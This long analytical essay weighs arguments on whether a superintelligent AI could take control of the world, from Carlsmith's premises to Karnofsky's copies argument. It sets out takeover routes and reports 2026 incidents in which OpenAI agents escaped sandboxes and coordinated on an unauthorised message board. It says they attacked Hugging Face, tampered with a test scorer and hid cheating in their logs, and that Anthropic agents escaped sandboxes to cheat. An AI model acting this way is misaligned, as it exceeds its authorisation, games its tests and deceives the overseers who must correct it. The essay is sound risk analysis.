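The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do.

Yudkowsky's term "Vingean uncertainty" comes from this problem. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result better than the moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the stronger we think a chess program is, the less sure we are of its next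 move and the surer we are that it will win.

It can be possible to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives him through a city to the airport. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive because he knows where the friend is trying to go and that the friend can drive.

A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* shows where this confidence comes from. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. You might give one move 60 per cent, another 30 and a third 10. A second machine, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random using your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays the 10 per cent move, you suspect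 the move is stronger than you thought, whereas if RandomBlue plays it, you assume it picked a bad move by chance. So your belief about who will win depends on how you think the machine chooses its moves, which your list of probabilities doesn't include.

On this account, people who ask Soares exactly how a superintelligence would win are asking him to be as good a strategist as the superintelligence. If he could give the whole plan, the AI would not be far ahead of us, so his inability to name the method is what he should expect if he is right.

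It is also what he should expect if he is wrong. Someone who can't say how Stockfish would beat him at chess can't say how a pocket calculator would do it either, and in the case of the calculator the reason is that it wouldn't. Vingean uncertainty therefore removes an objection to the argument without giving us a reason to believe its conclusion. That reason has to come from evidence about the player. Deep Blue's programmers had such evidence because they had watched it play. (Critics have a further complaint, that nobody could test a claim of this kind.)

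Soares should still be able to name some possible methods. A beginner can't find a grandmaster's best move but can usually find one that would hurt, such as taking an undefended rook. Similarly, a superintelligence could use any plan that human experts can find. We should become somewhat less worried if experts searched hard and found nothing that came close to working, and more worried if they found something that nearly worked. By this standard, RAND's failure to rule out engineered pathogens counts a little in Soares's favour, and titotal's findings about diamond nanomachines count a little against him.

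Intelligence also helps more in some tasks than in others. *Vingean uncertainty* notes that the reasoning can fail in a simple, closed domain where we already know the best way to play. Even the most intelligent player can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives another limit, which is that a beginner can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. Some parts of the physical world are more like noughts and crosses. For example, no strategy would make 12,000 warheads cover all the world's farmland. Other tasks, such as persuading people, seem to leave far more room for intelligence to help.

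### Many routes to the same end

If a superintelligence could take control in many different ways, showing that one of them would fail is not very reassuring. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a takeover, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. So the chance that at least one works is about 40 per cent, even though a critic could correctly call each one unlikely.

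The calculation changes if the routes all fail for the same reason. Suppose all ten work if the AI can keep a large project secret and fail otherwise, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it can. The chance that at least one route works is then also 5 per cent, and adding another hundred routes like these wouldn't change it.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there are ten routes, and a 90 per cent chance that a common obstacle blocks them all. If each route has a 50 per cent chance of working without the obstacle, each has a 5 per cent chance overall, and the chance that at least one works is about 10 per cent. If the obstacle has only a 50 per cent chance of existing, and each route has a 10 per cent chance without it, each route's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one works is about 33 per cent.

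The proposed routes have much in common. RAND's team found that an AI would need the same abilities in every scenario it examined, including deceiving people and avoiding detection. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith noticed something similar when he tried to think of ways that an AI could gain a decisive advantage. Nanotechnology and biotechnology seemed uniquely frightening to him, especially when combined with almost unlimited hacking ability. Without them, he wrote, "the stories get harder to tell", including stories that rely on persuasion, economic power or the seizure of ordinary weapons. He granted that the largest danger might be something nobody has thought of. Soares replied that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, the direct hacking of human minds and unknown physics were easily enough for his argument.

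Because the routes share obstacles, anyone who starts from 5 per cent for each should end up with a total much nearer to 10 per cent than to 40. But those obstacles are mostly limits on what the AI can do, and a system that could get past them would find many routes open at once. Someone who is confident that a superintelligence could deceive us undetected has no reason to start from 5 per cent. People who disagree about the routes therefore mostly disagree about a few general abilities, which is a good reason to ask about those abilities directly.

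The starting figures need care too. Many people hesitate to assign a probability as low as 0.1 per cent to something they can imagine, and 5 per cent feels modest. Twenty independent routes at 5 per cent each give a combined probability of 64 per cent, while ten at 0.1 per cent give only 1 per cent. The total therefore grows when people estimate each route generously and then list more routes.

### The cost of adding detail

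A takeover is more probable if there are more ways it could happen, but describing one of those ways in more detail makes that account less probable, because every added detail also has to be true. If a story depends on ten choices by its author, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of being right.

People often judge a specific scenario to be more likely than the general outcome it includes. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Forecasters who read about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those who read only about a break, because the invasion gave them a reason they could picture. But both events together can't be more likely than a break alone,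 since every future with both events includes a break.

Yudkowsky and Soares ran into this difficulty in the second part of their book, a story about an AI called Sable and the company that builds it, Galvanic. According to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a note by AI in Context, which made a video version, Galvanic sets Sable to work on a large set of maths problems, and a pandemic eventually comes in several waves. Yudkowsky and Soares chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. They could have skipped most of the plot by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

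In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II* states that the story "isn't a prediction" and warns against fixating on one narrative, since choices that each seem plausible can together make an unlikely story. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that readers could easily find implausible details in any story they told, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

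It's a fair challenge, because optimists have to add details too. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that Sable's route is one of many that all end the same way. This is the claim their critics doubt, and a story about one route can't show how the others end.

"AI 2027" has had similar trouble. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain through the coming years, a few months at a time, and has two endings, only one of which humanity survives. Larsen later worked on a sequel, "AI 2040". CNN credited him with trying to add detail to the doomsday scenarios, but criticized even his most optimistic version for ending with machines taking over "at some vague juncture". In the same report, Xing calls appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving".

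People who warn about AI can feel that no answer will satisfy their readers, who dismiss a story with a company, a virus and a date as science fiction and a story without them as too vague. The complaint is partly fair, since it is unreasonable to demand a detailed story and then dismiss it for having details.

But the critics mostly want detail about how the doubtful steps would work. Xing wants to know how the AI would bring the right materials together in the right order at the right temperature, and naming the company doesn't answer that. A hundred-page scenario can still pass over the doubtful step in a sentence. RAND's study has no characters or plot, but it is more informative than any of these stories about whether a nuclear war could kill everyone. The stories are more useful for showing what a loss of control might look like from the inside, and in what order things might happen.

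### Turning the argument into a number

Carlsmith listed what would have to be true for AI to take power from humanity by 2070, with as little storytelling as possible, and gave each claim a probability. He focused on what he called APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning that they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

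Each of his probabilities assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
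| Some of them seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 per cent. By this he means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. Humans could survive such an event, so his figure isn't an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

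In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He had warned readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", since his total ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 when he gave the premises low and high probabilities, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. AI companies now openly compete to build systems that plan and act by themselves, so a reader today might well raise the probabilities of the first two premises. Setting both at 95 per cent and leaving the rest unchanged gives a total of about 9 per cent.

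The fifth premise, on whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power, is closest to the control question. Carlsmith gave it 40 per cent without naming a pathway. He listed things that would help an AI gain power, such as money, computing power, human workers and automated factories, and asked how hard each would be to get. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and many kinds of research need laboratories that people would notice. Humans with improved defences would also oppose the AI. But he pointed out that humans could lose power without any single AI taking control. No one human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in it, and many competing AIs could leave humans in the same position.

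His list gives people specific abilities to examine, rather than a plot or a bare claim about intelligence. Investigators can ask how easily an AI could rent computers or hire workers, even if they don't know what it would do with them.

### The objection to multiplying

Soares thought that Carlsmith's figure was much too low, and blamed part of the error on the method. People like to seem reasonably uncertain about each step, so they choose probabilities near 50 per cent. If every step gets 50 per cent, the result depends only on the number of steps, so six steps give about 1.5 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between these, and Soares worried that it reflected the number of steps more than the evidence.

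Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares's example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him even odds at each stage, which put his overall chance at about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination. Silver's multiplication was correct, but the stages were connected. Whatever got Trump through the early stages also made him more likely to get through the later ones, so his odds at the fifth or sixth should have been far better than even.

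Soares caught himself making the same mistake. On a version of the argument that Carlsmith had shortened to three premises, he gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a total of 77. His quick guesses for all six premises gave 69 per cent for the same outcome. He also showed that the method can easily make survival look unlikely. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, with chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, then humanity has only a 22.5 per cent chance of surviving. These were not his real estimates, but they show how much the result depends on whether the conditions listed are for catastrophe or for survival.

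Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of the parts. When a hidden factor connects the steps, he would make that factor a premise and estimate its probability directly. For Trump, the premise would be that he was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith also denied that survival strictly requires all three items on Soares's list, since even a research community that isn't very competent might solve an easy problem.

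Pessimists can face the same objection. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a dialogue between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir. Doomimir argues that some two dozen things might change once an AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that humans won't find a working solution to all of them on the first attempt. Simplicia asks whether this isn't the same reasoning he has derided elsewhere.

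Using the objection alongside the argument from many routes raises a similar problem. Positive correlation raises the probability that every step succeeds but lowers the probability that at least one route does. Anyone who faults Carlsmith for treating his premises as too separate should be equally unwilling to treat ten routes to takeover as independent. Soares can be consistent if he thinks that a single factor, the AI's superior thinking, makes the later steps likely and opens most of the routes, but his whole case then depends on how strong that factor is.

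The method of calculation explains only part of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates. On the three-premise version, Carlsmith gave the premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, while Soares gave them 85, 95 and 95, which makes Soares's total about 17 times as high. The first premise, that someone will be able to build such systems by 2070, accounts for a factor of only 1.3. The second, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, accounts for 2.7. The third, that dangerous systems would disempower humanity once people had put them to use, accounts for almost 5, by far the largest factor.

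Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about this partly because Soares thinks an AI is unlikely to be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy for this view and was considering a change to his fifth premise. They also disagreed about how people would react to a disaster that fell short of extinction. Soares pointed to Covid, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would not even stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and tried to kill everyone with a biological weapon, but killed only 50 million people before humans shut it down. He could readily imagine countries banning the relevant AI research after that and threatening to bomb any country that continued it. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds,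 but he didn't expect one to happen.

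## The comparison with a hostile insider

People who protect computer networks often have to act against an opponent whose plans they don't know. Suppose a bank finds that a skilled intruder has an administrator's password. The security team can't tell whether he wants to steal money, sell customers' data or shut down the cash machines, but it cancels the password at once because he could use it for any of these. People who prefer to ask whether AI could take control think we should treat a highly capable AI similarly, and worry about what it could gain access to before we know what it would do with that access.

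This is standard practice in computer security. Engineers follow a principle called "assume breach", designing a network as though an attacker has already got in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the same idea into its 2020 guidance on "zero trust". A machine on an older company network could usually connect to most of the others. Under zero trust, no person or machine is trusted just for being inside the network. The network checks each request separately and grants only the access that the task needs.

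An insider is someone with legitimate access to a system they could harm. The usual US government definitions describe an insider threat as the potential for such a person to do harm through that access, intentionally or not. This includes an angry engineer who deletes the backups and a clerk who e-mails the payroll to a stranger by mistake. The definitions are about people, but they fit an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) fairly well once a company gives it a password.

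Security practice supports limits on anyone with wide access, but it doesn't support treating every capable insider as an enemy. In the bank example, the bank knew the intruder was hostile because it had caught him breaking in. It wouldn't cancel the password of an administrator it had hired just because he was good at his job. It would keep a record of what he did and have a second person approve his large transfers.

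Security teams also ask the pathway question. They write a threat model, which lists the ways an attacker might do damage, and use it to decide where to set limits, without waiting for the list to be complete.

### Enough copies to rival humanity

Holden Karnofsky's argument about AI doesn't require a superintelligence, just as an insider doesn't have to be a genius to ruin a bank. In a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes, he asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and that these systems can do research and plan about as well as people can. He asked whether they would win, meaning they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. In terms of the four steps, he assumed that the AIs would try (T) and argued only over whether they could succeed (C).

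His answer depends on how many of them there would be. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just finished training one owns enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, on how much computation it might take to match a human worker. He assumed 10^30 operations for the training and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. Then

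10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years. The computation used to create one AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compares that number with the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion, and with the US armed forces, which the copies would outnumber by more than a hundred to one.

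The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the computers used for it could run about 300 million copies. If the same training took four months, the computers must be three times as powerful, and they could run more than 900 million.

The total is only as reliable as the two figures used to calculate it. Karnofsky chose figures that would suit an AI built by about 2036, and he says that Cotra's central estimates would give an even larger population. But if an AI took a thousand times less computation to train and no less to run, its owner could run only about 300,000 copies for a year. By Karnofsky's estimate, that is more than Google's whole staff, but it is too few to rival humanity.

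He expects the population to grow whatever its initial size. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could research how to run more copies on the same machines. Each might have the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader. He thinks they could number in the billions fairly quickly and that their "virtual economy" could become at least as large as ours.

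However, unlike 300 million people, 300 million copies of one worker would share the same blind spots, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest. Extra workers also can't speed up many kinds of work. A cell culture that takes a week to grow will still take a week. Karnofsky's arithmetic is a good reason to expect a very large workforce, but we can't infer from it how much that workforce could get done outside a computer.

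To show why the number matters, he compares the AIs with a population of highly skilled humans on another planet. There are about as many of them as of us, their number is growing fast, and they are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about an equally large population of AIs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the related image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). Quartz describes these geniuses as smarter than Nobel laureates, which makes them more capable than Karnofsky's AIs, and Amodei doesn't assume they are hostile.

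### "They have no bodies" and "we would notice"

The people on the other planet have no bodies on Earth, and neither would the AIs. Karnofsky replies that they could pay, persuade or threaten humans into helping them, and could operate robots or military equipment remotely. He also expects that humans will already have put AIs in charge of much of this equipment because doing so is profitable.

He takes switching off the servers more seriously. If everyone realised the AIs were hostile, he writes, people could attack the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need at least one site of their own where nobody could shut them down. He suggests that human allies could buy or rent it for them, so it would look like ordinary property. Once the site was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

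This is a rough pathway, which Karnofsky means only as an illustration. It lacks details that Eric Xing, the critic who asked for a chain of physical evidence, would want. Karnofsky says the AIs might build factories and military robots at their site, but he does not say where the machine tools would come from or how long the work would take. He would answer that a population of that size would find some way, which repeats the argument from many routes.

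He responds to the objection that we would notice by saying that we probably would see some warning signs, but he doubts they would be enough to stop a takeover. A population that is ready to revolt mostly avoids isolated attacks that are bound to fail, and fighting can start very suddenly once people see that enough others will join them. He expected "scattered incidents" in which AI systems caused trouble, but didn't expect the world to stop using AI because of them.

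That prediction has held up well so far, but it also makes his argument harder to test. Good behavior by AI systems fits the argument because they may be waiting, and misbehavior by a few fits it because he predicted scattered incidents.

A third objection is that many companies and governments will have AIs, so each can hold the others in check. Karnofsky thinks this would be little help if the AIs were willing to side with one another against us, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs against that of humans. His reply relies on the premise that the AIs work together, but AIs from rival companies might have no more reason to cooperate with one another than with their owners.

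He also doesn't think we would be safe if people kept the number of AIs low. The world would then be full of computers on which a single escaped AI could copy itself, with few other AIs competing for the space. Borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, he calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

### What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic

Karnofsky had to use hypothetical AIs in 2022, but four years later investigators could read messages that more than a thousand real AIs had written to each other.

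OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could break into software. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the company had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had put each agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate software from everything else. The agents still found a way to leave each other messages. Some had already done so during training in May, and by the end of that month agents had also gained access to the internet.

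In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the week from 7 to 13 July. Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky had used, and Wijk work at METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. The three researchers found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

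The agents got into Hugging Face's servers and took data. They also got into a computer cluster inside OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they obtained secret keys and credentials there that exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet. In its report, OpenAI called the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

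When OpenAI first described the attack on Hugging Face in July, it said that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had worked out a way to cheat within four hours, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject an answer if it could detect how they had got it, so they tried to trick the scorer or tamper with it.

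In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents tried to hide evidence of cheating in the records of their own actions, but "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst cases the team found, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

The attack injured no one and did little economic damage. OpenAI shut down the internal model responsible for most of the activity, encrypted it and restricted its researchers' access. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed some of its research and strengthened its monitoring. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, and the investigators did not examine that part.

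Anthropic and Meta have reported similar problems on a smaller scale, according to The Indian Express. The Decoder writes that in Anthropic's case, agents got out of their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

### How far the comparison holds

The incident at OpenAI gives us something to check Karnofsky's argument and the insider comparison against, and much of both holds up.

OpenAI had given the agents a sandbox and a shared service for installing software, and they got the rest of the access they needed for themselves. In that respect they resembled an employee who has a key to one office and soon finds a way into the others. Agents that do ordinary work for a company often start with more access than these did, because they can't do the work without it.

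They were also fast. According to Greenblatt, more than 50 agents posted on the new message board within a few hours of its first message. When one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. A human insider who learns something useful has to find colleagues he can trust and explain it to them, and any of them may report him.

Karnofsky left coordination more open than any other part of his premise. He said little about how AIs would find one another, suggesting only e-mail. These agents coordinated even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. Shivam describes an agent that handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and other agents often passed on parts of the work. Some agents put their own tasks at risk, or deliberately ended their runs, to gather information for the rest.

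The incident doesn't show that AIs from different developers would side with each other, because all the agents came from one company and a single internal model accounted for most of the activity. About 500 of the agents on the board never joined the attack. One of them worked out what the attackers were doing, judged it malicious and stayed away.

The incident is also some evidence about whether we would notice. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* recounts that the agents used the shared service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it without discovering the message board, and the agents soon had a new board. The Indian Express reports that the agents broke into one system after another for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. People did notice in the end, but late, even though these agents weren't making much effort to hide from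 humans.

The comparison is weakest on what an AI needs to keep running. A bank can dismiss a dishonest employee, but he can still think and plan at home. An AI can do nothing unless somebody supplies it with electricity and working chips, so OpenAI could end its model's part in the affair by switching it off.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at best, enough for ten copies, and draws about 700 watts. By this rough calculation, Karnofsky's population of 300 million copies would need 30 million chips and about 21 gigawatts, roughly two thirds of Britain's average electricity demand. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but a population of that size would be very hard to hide, or to keep running after a break with the humans who run the grid. One million copies would need only 100,000 chips and 70 megawatts, which a single large data centre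 can supply.

So the AIs would depend on us for a long time, even if there were many of them. RAND's researchers reached the same conclusion when they listed the ability to operate without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to cause extinction. Karnofsky could reply that this dependence protects us only while we are willing to use it. Once hospitals, banks and armies run on AI, switching it off would be a disaster in itself, and people would hesitate. That seems right, but people who hesitate could still switch it off, and the likely hesitation gives governments a reason to make sure they could still manage without AI.

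### Early insiders or badly contained tests

Whether the agents were hostile is harder to say, and people who have read the same reports disagree about what they mean.

Some see the agents as early versions of the insiders that Karnofsky described. Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face, set up a message board or alter records. They recognised several times that they might not have permission, but TechRadar reports that they always ended up putting the task first. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as writing afterwards that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She added that she wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

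Her judgement deserves attention because she spent days with the transcripts. But "50% of the way" is an intuition, because nobody knows how much remains. The agents had no robots, no territory and no way of keeping their servers running against OpenAI's wishes. If those turn out to be the hardest things to get, 50% is far too high.

There was also evidence from before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and The Decoder notes that it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run by themselves without the knowledge of the humans in charge. The word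 "minimal" matters because starting such a group is much easier than keeping it going once people are looking for it.

Others see a badly run test. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, had weakened their safeguards and had given them some tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, which TechRadar reports was by design. An agent that can't succeed honestly and has just been told to break into things is likely to try breaking into something else. Even when the agents tried to cover their tracks, they were worried only about the scorer. On this view, the July incident shows that OpenAI's sandbox was poor and that its training had rewarded agents for passing tests by any available means. The incidents at Anthropic fit the same explanation, since its agents also escaped to cheat on tasks.

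The findings on motive support this second view and count against describing the swarm as an attempt to seize power. An agent that breaks into a company to pass an exam is very different from one that wants to rule the company. But the usual definition of an insider threat includes unintended harm, and Hugging Face's servers were no safer because the agents only wanted a good score. It is also unclear how far agents with this motive would go. These agents tried to take control of what was grading them, and a more capable group might decide that it also had to control the people who could change the grade.

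The two views are closer than they sound, since both accept that the agents broke out, organised themselves and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. They disagree about whether better tests and training would remove the behaviour or whether it would come back in a form that is harder to see. That depends on what an AI would want, which we can't determine from its capability to take control alone.

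The published evidence can't settle it either. The three investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the week they could examine and limited them to questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. They could not run the model behind most of the attack, and they had to read the transcripts using another OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' own reasons. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have caught it.

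According to The Decoder, METR said before the investigators' report came out that a thorough inquiry would have to determine whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular parts of their training. If small changes to the test made the behaviour disappear, the case for blaming a badly contained test would be much stronger. That explanation would be hard to maintain if the agents behaved the same way in ordinary work, with tasks they could solve honestly.

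### Amodei's warning about the internet

Amodei made the best-known prediction based on the July incident. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, he published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reported his warning that, unless they did, AI could be capable of "leading a swarm that could take over the entire internet" within six to twelve months.

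In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that it would be easy to dismiss the Hugging Face incident because nobody was hurt. He imagines a more capable swarm with "a similar level of *misalignment*", meaning that its goals would be about as far from what its developers intended as the first swarm's were. Given how fast AI is improving, he worries that six to twelve months later such a swarm might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

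Amodei was describing what a swarm might be able to do between about March and September 2027, if developers had made no progress on its goals. He called this a worry, but he gave no probability and did not predict that it would happen. The newspaper's summary keeps the dates and the word "could", but leaves out the botnet, the estimate of damage and the assumption about the swarm's goals.

Those details make the claim smaller than the headline version. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would make it one of the most expensive disasters in history, but that is below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which itself falls well short of anyone losing power for good. A hijacked internet would be terrible for hospitals, banks and food deliveries, and people could die. But the hijacked computers would still be in buildings that people own, running on electricity that people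 supply. Amodei's swarm would have taken over a great deal of machinery, but control also requires keeping it against determined resistance, and the swarm would not have shown that it could.

Amodei also runs an AI company, and dramatic claims about his product's power could help sell it. This is a reason to check his claims against other evidence, especially Wijk and colleagues' report, on which his description of the incident relies. It is a weaker reason to dismiss him, because he was asking for his own industry to slow down.

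In a follow-up from November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His first proposal was that every leading AI company should let outside evaluators work in its offices with roughly the access of an employee. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some such evaluators.

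## Whether greater intelligence brings the power to win

Karnofsky's 300 million copies and Amodei's country of geniuses are dangerous only if a great deal of intelligence can overcome the advantages humans start with, such as land, factories and weapons. Many critics who expect AI to become extremely clever still doubt that cleverness would enable it to take these things from us.

Toby Walsh, a professor in Sydney, argues in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* that Bostrom's paper-clip story "confuses intelligence with power". An AI that wanted to cover the planet with paper-clip factories would need planning permission. If it got permission, the public would protest, interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers. Obstacles like these stop even very intelligent people from imposing their will on everyone else.

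But the friction Walsh describes works best against those who ask for permission, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July didn't ask for any. Neighbours and planning officers wouldn't hear about a stolen password, so this friction would slow an AI down mainly when it had to build something large in the open, such as a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They distinguish how well a system performs tasks from its power, meaning how far it can change its surroundings. In their view, humans owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence, and having AI as a tool makes people more powerful too. According to a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they consider superintelligence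 "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect people and organisations to stay in control. *AI as Normal Technology* describes methods of control familiar from other kinds of engineering, including audits, circuit breakers that halt a process when something goes wrong, and giving each system only the access it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to gain influence slowly. They separate the invention of a technology from its development into useful products and its spread through society, as Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, explains. That is a good reason to expect hospitals and law firms to take years to adopt AI, but it is less reassuring about an AI that gains access without permission.

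Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concedes much more to them. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he expects fast progress over the next decade and agrees that nobody can design an AI to follow instructions predictably. He thinks the weakest step is the claim that a superintelligence would become powerful enough to kill everyone. He points to Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing, whose work helped the Allies win the Second World War. None of them gained much political power. Less brilliant politicians stayed in charge, because only governments could enrich uranium or intercept enemy messages on a large scale. But these scientists weren't trying to overthrow Roosevelt or Churchill, so their careers show that brilliance doesn't bring power by itself, not what it could do for someone seeking power.

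In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that human power comes from society. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from overseas. Bob benefits from what millions of other people worked out, and from banks and shops that will deal with him. An AI's power would similarly depend on whether people let it hold money, sign contracts or take jobs. Even within one society, intelligence seems to bring only a moderate advantage. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

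Grace's argument can also be used against the critics. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so they might do very well in a world where those things matter most.

### A small advantage, many times over

Someone who thinks intelligence brings control can reply that an AI wouldn't need to be a genius. The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that it would only have to make slightly better decisions than we do, consistently. It defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. By that definition, anything more intelligent than all of us together is already in control. But the definition doesn't settle the disagreement, because we would still have to ask whether a system that beats everyone at mathematics and programming is intelligent in this sense.

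The point about consistency is more useful. Suppose two sides compete for many small things, such as contracts, customers and votes, and one side has a 55 per cent chance of winning each. That side will win a majority of 101 contests about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 contests more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

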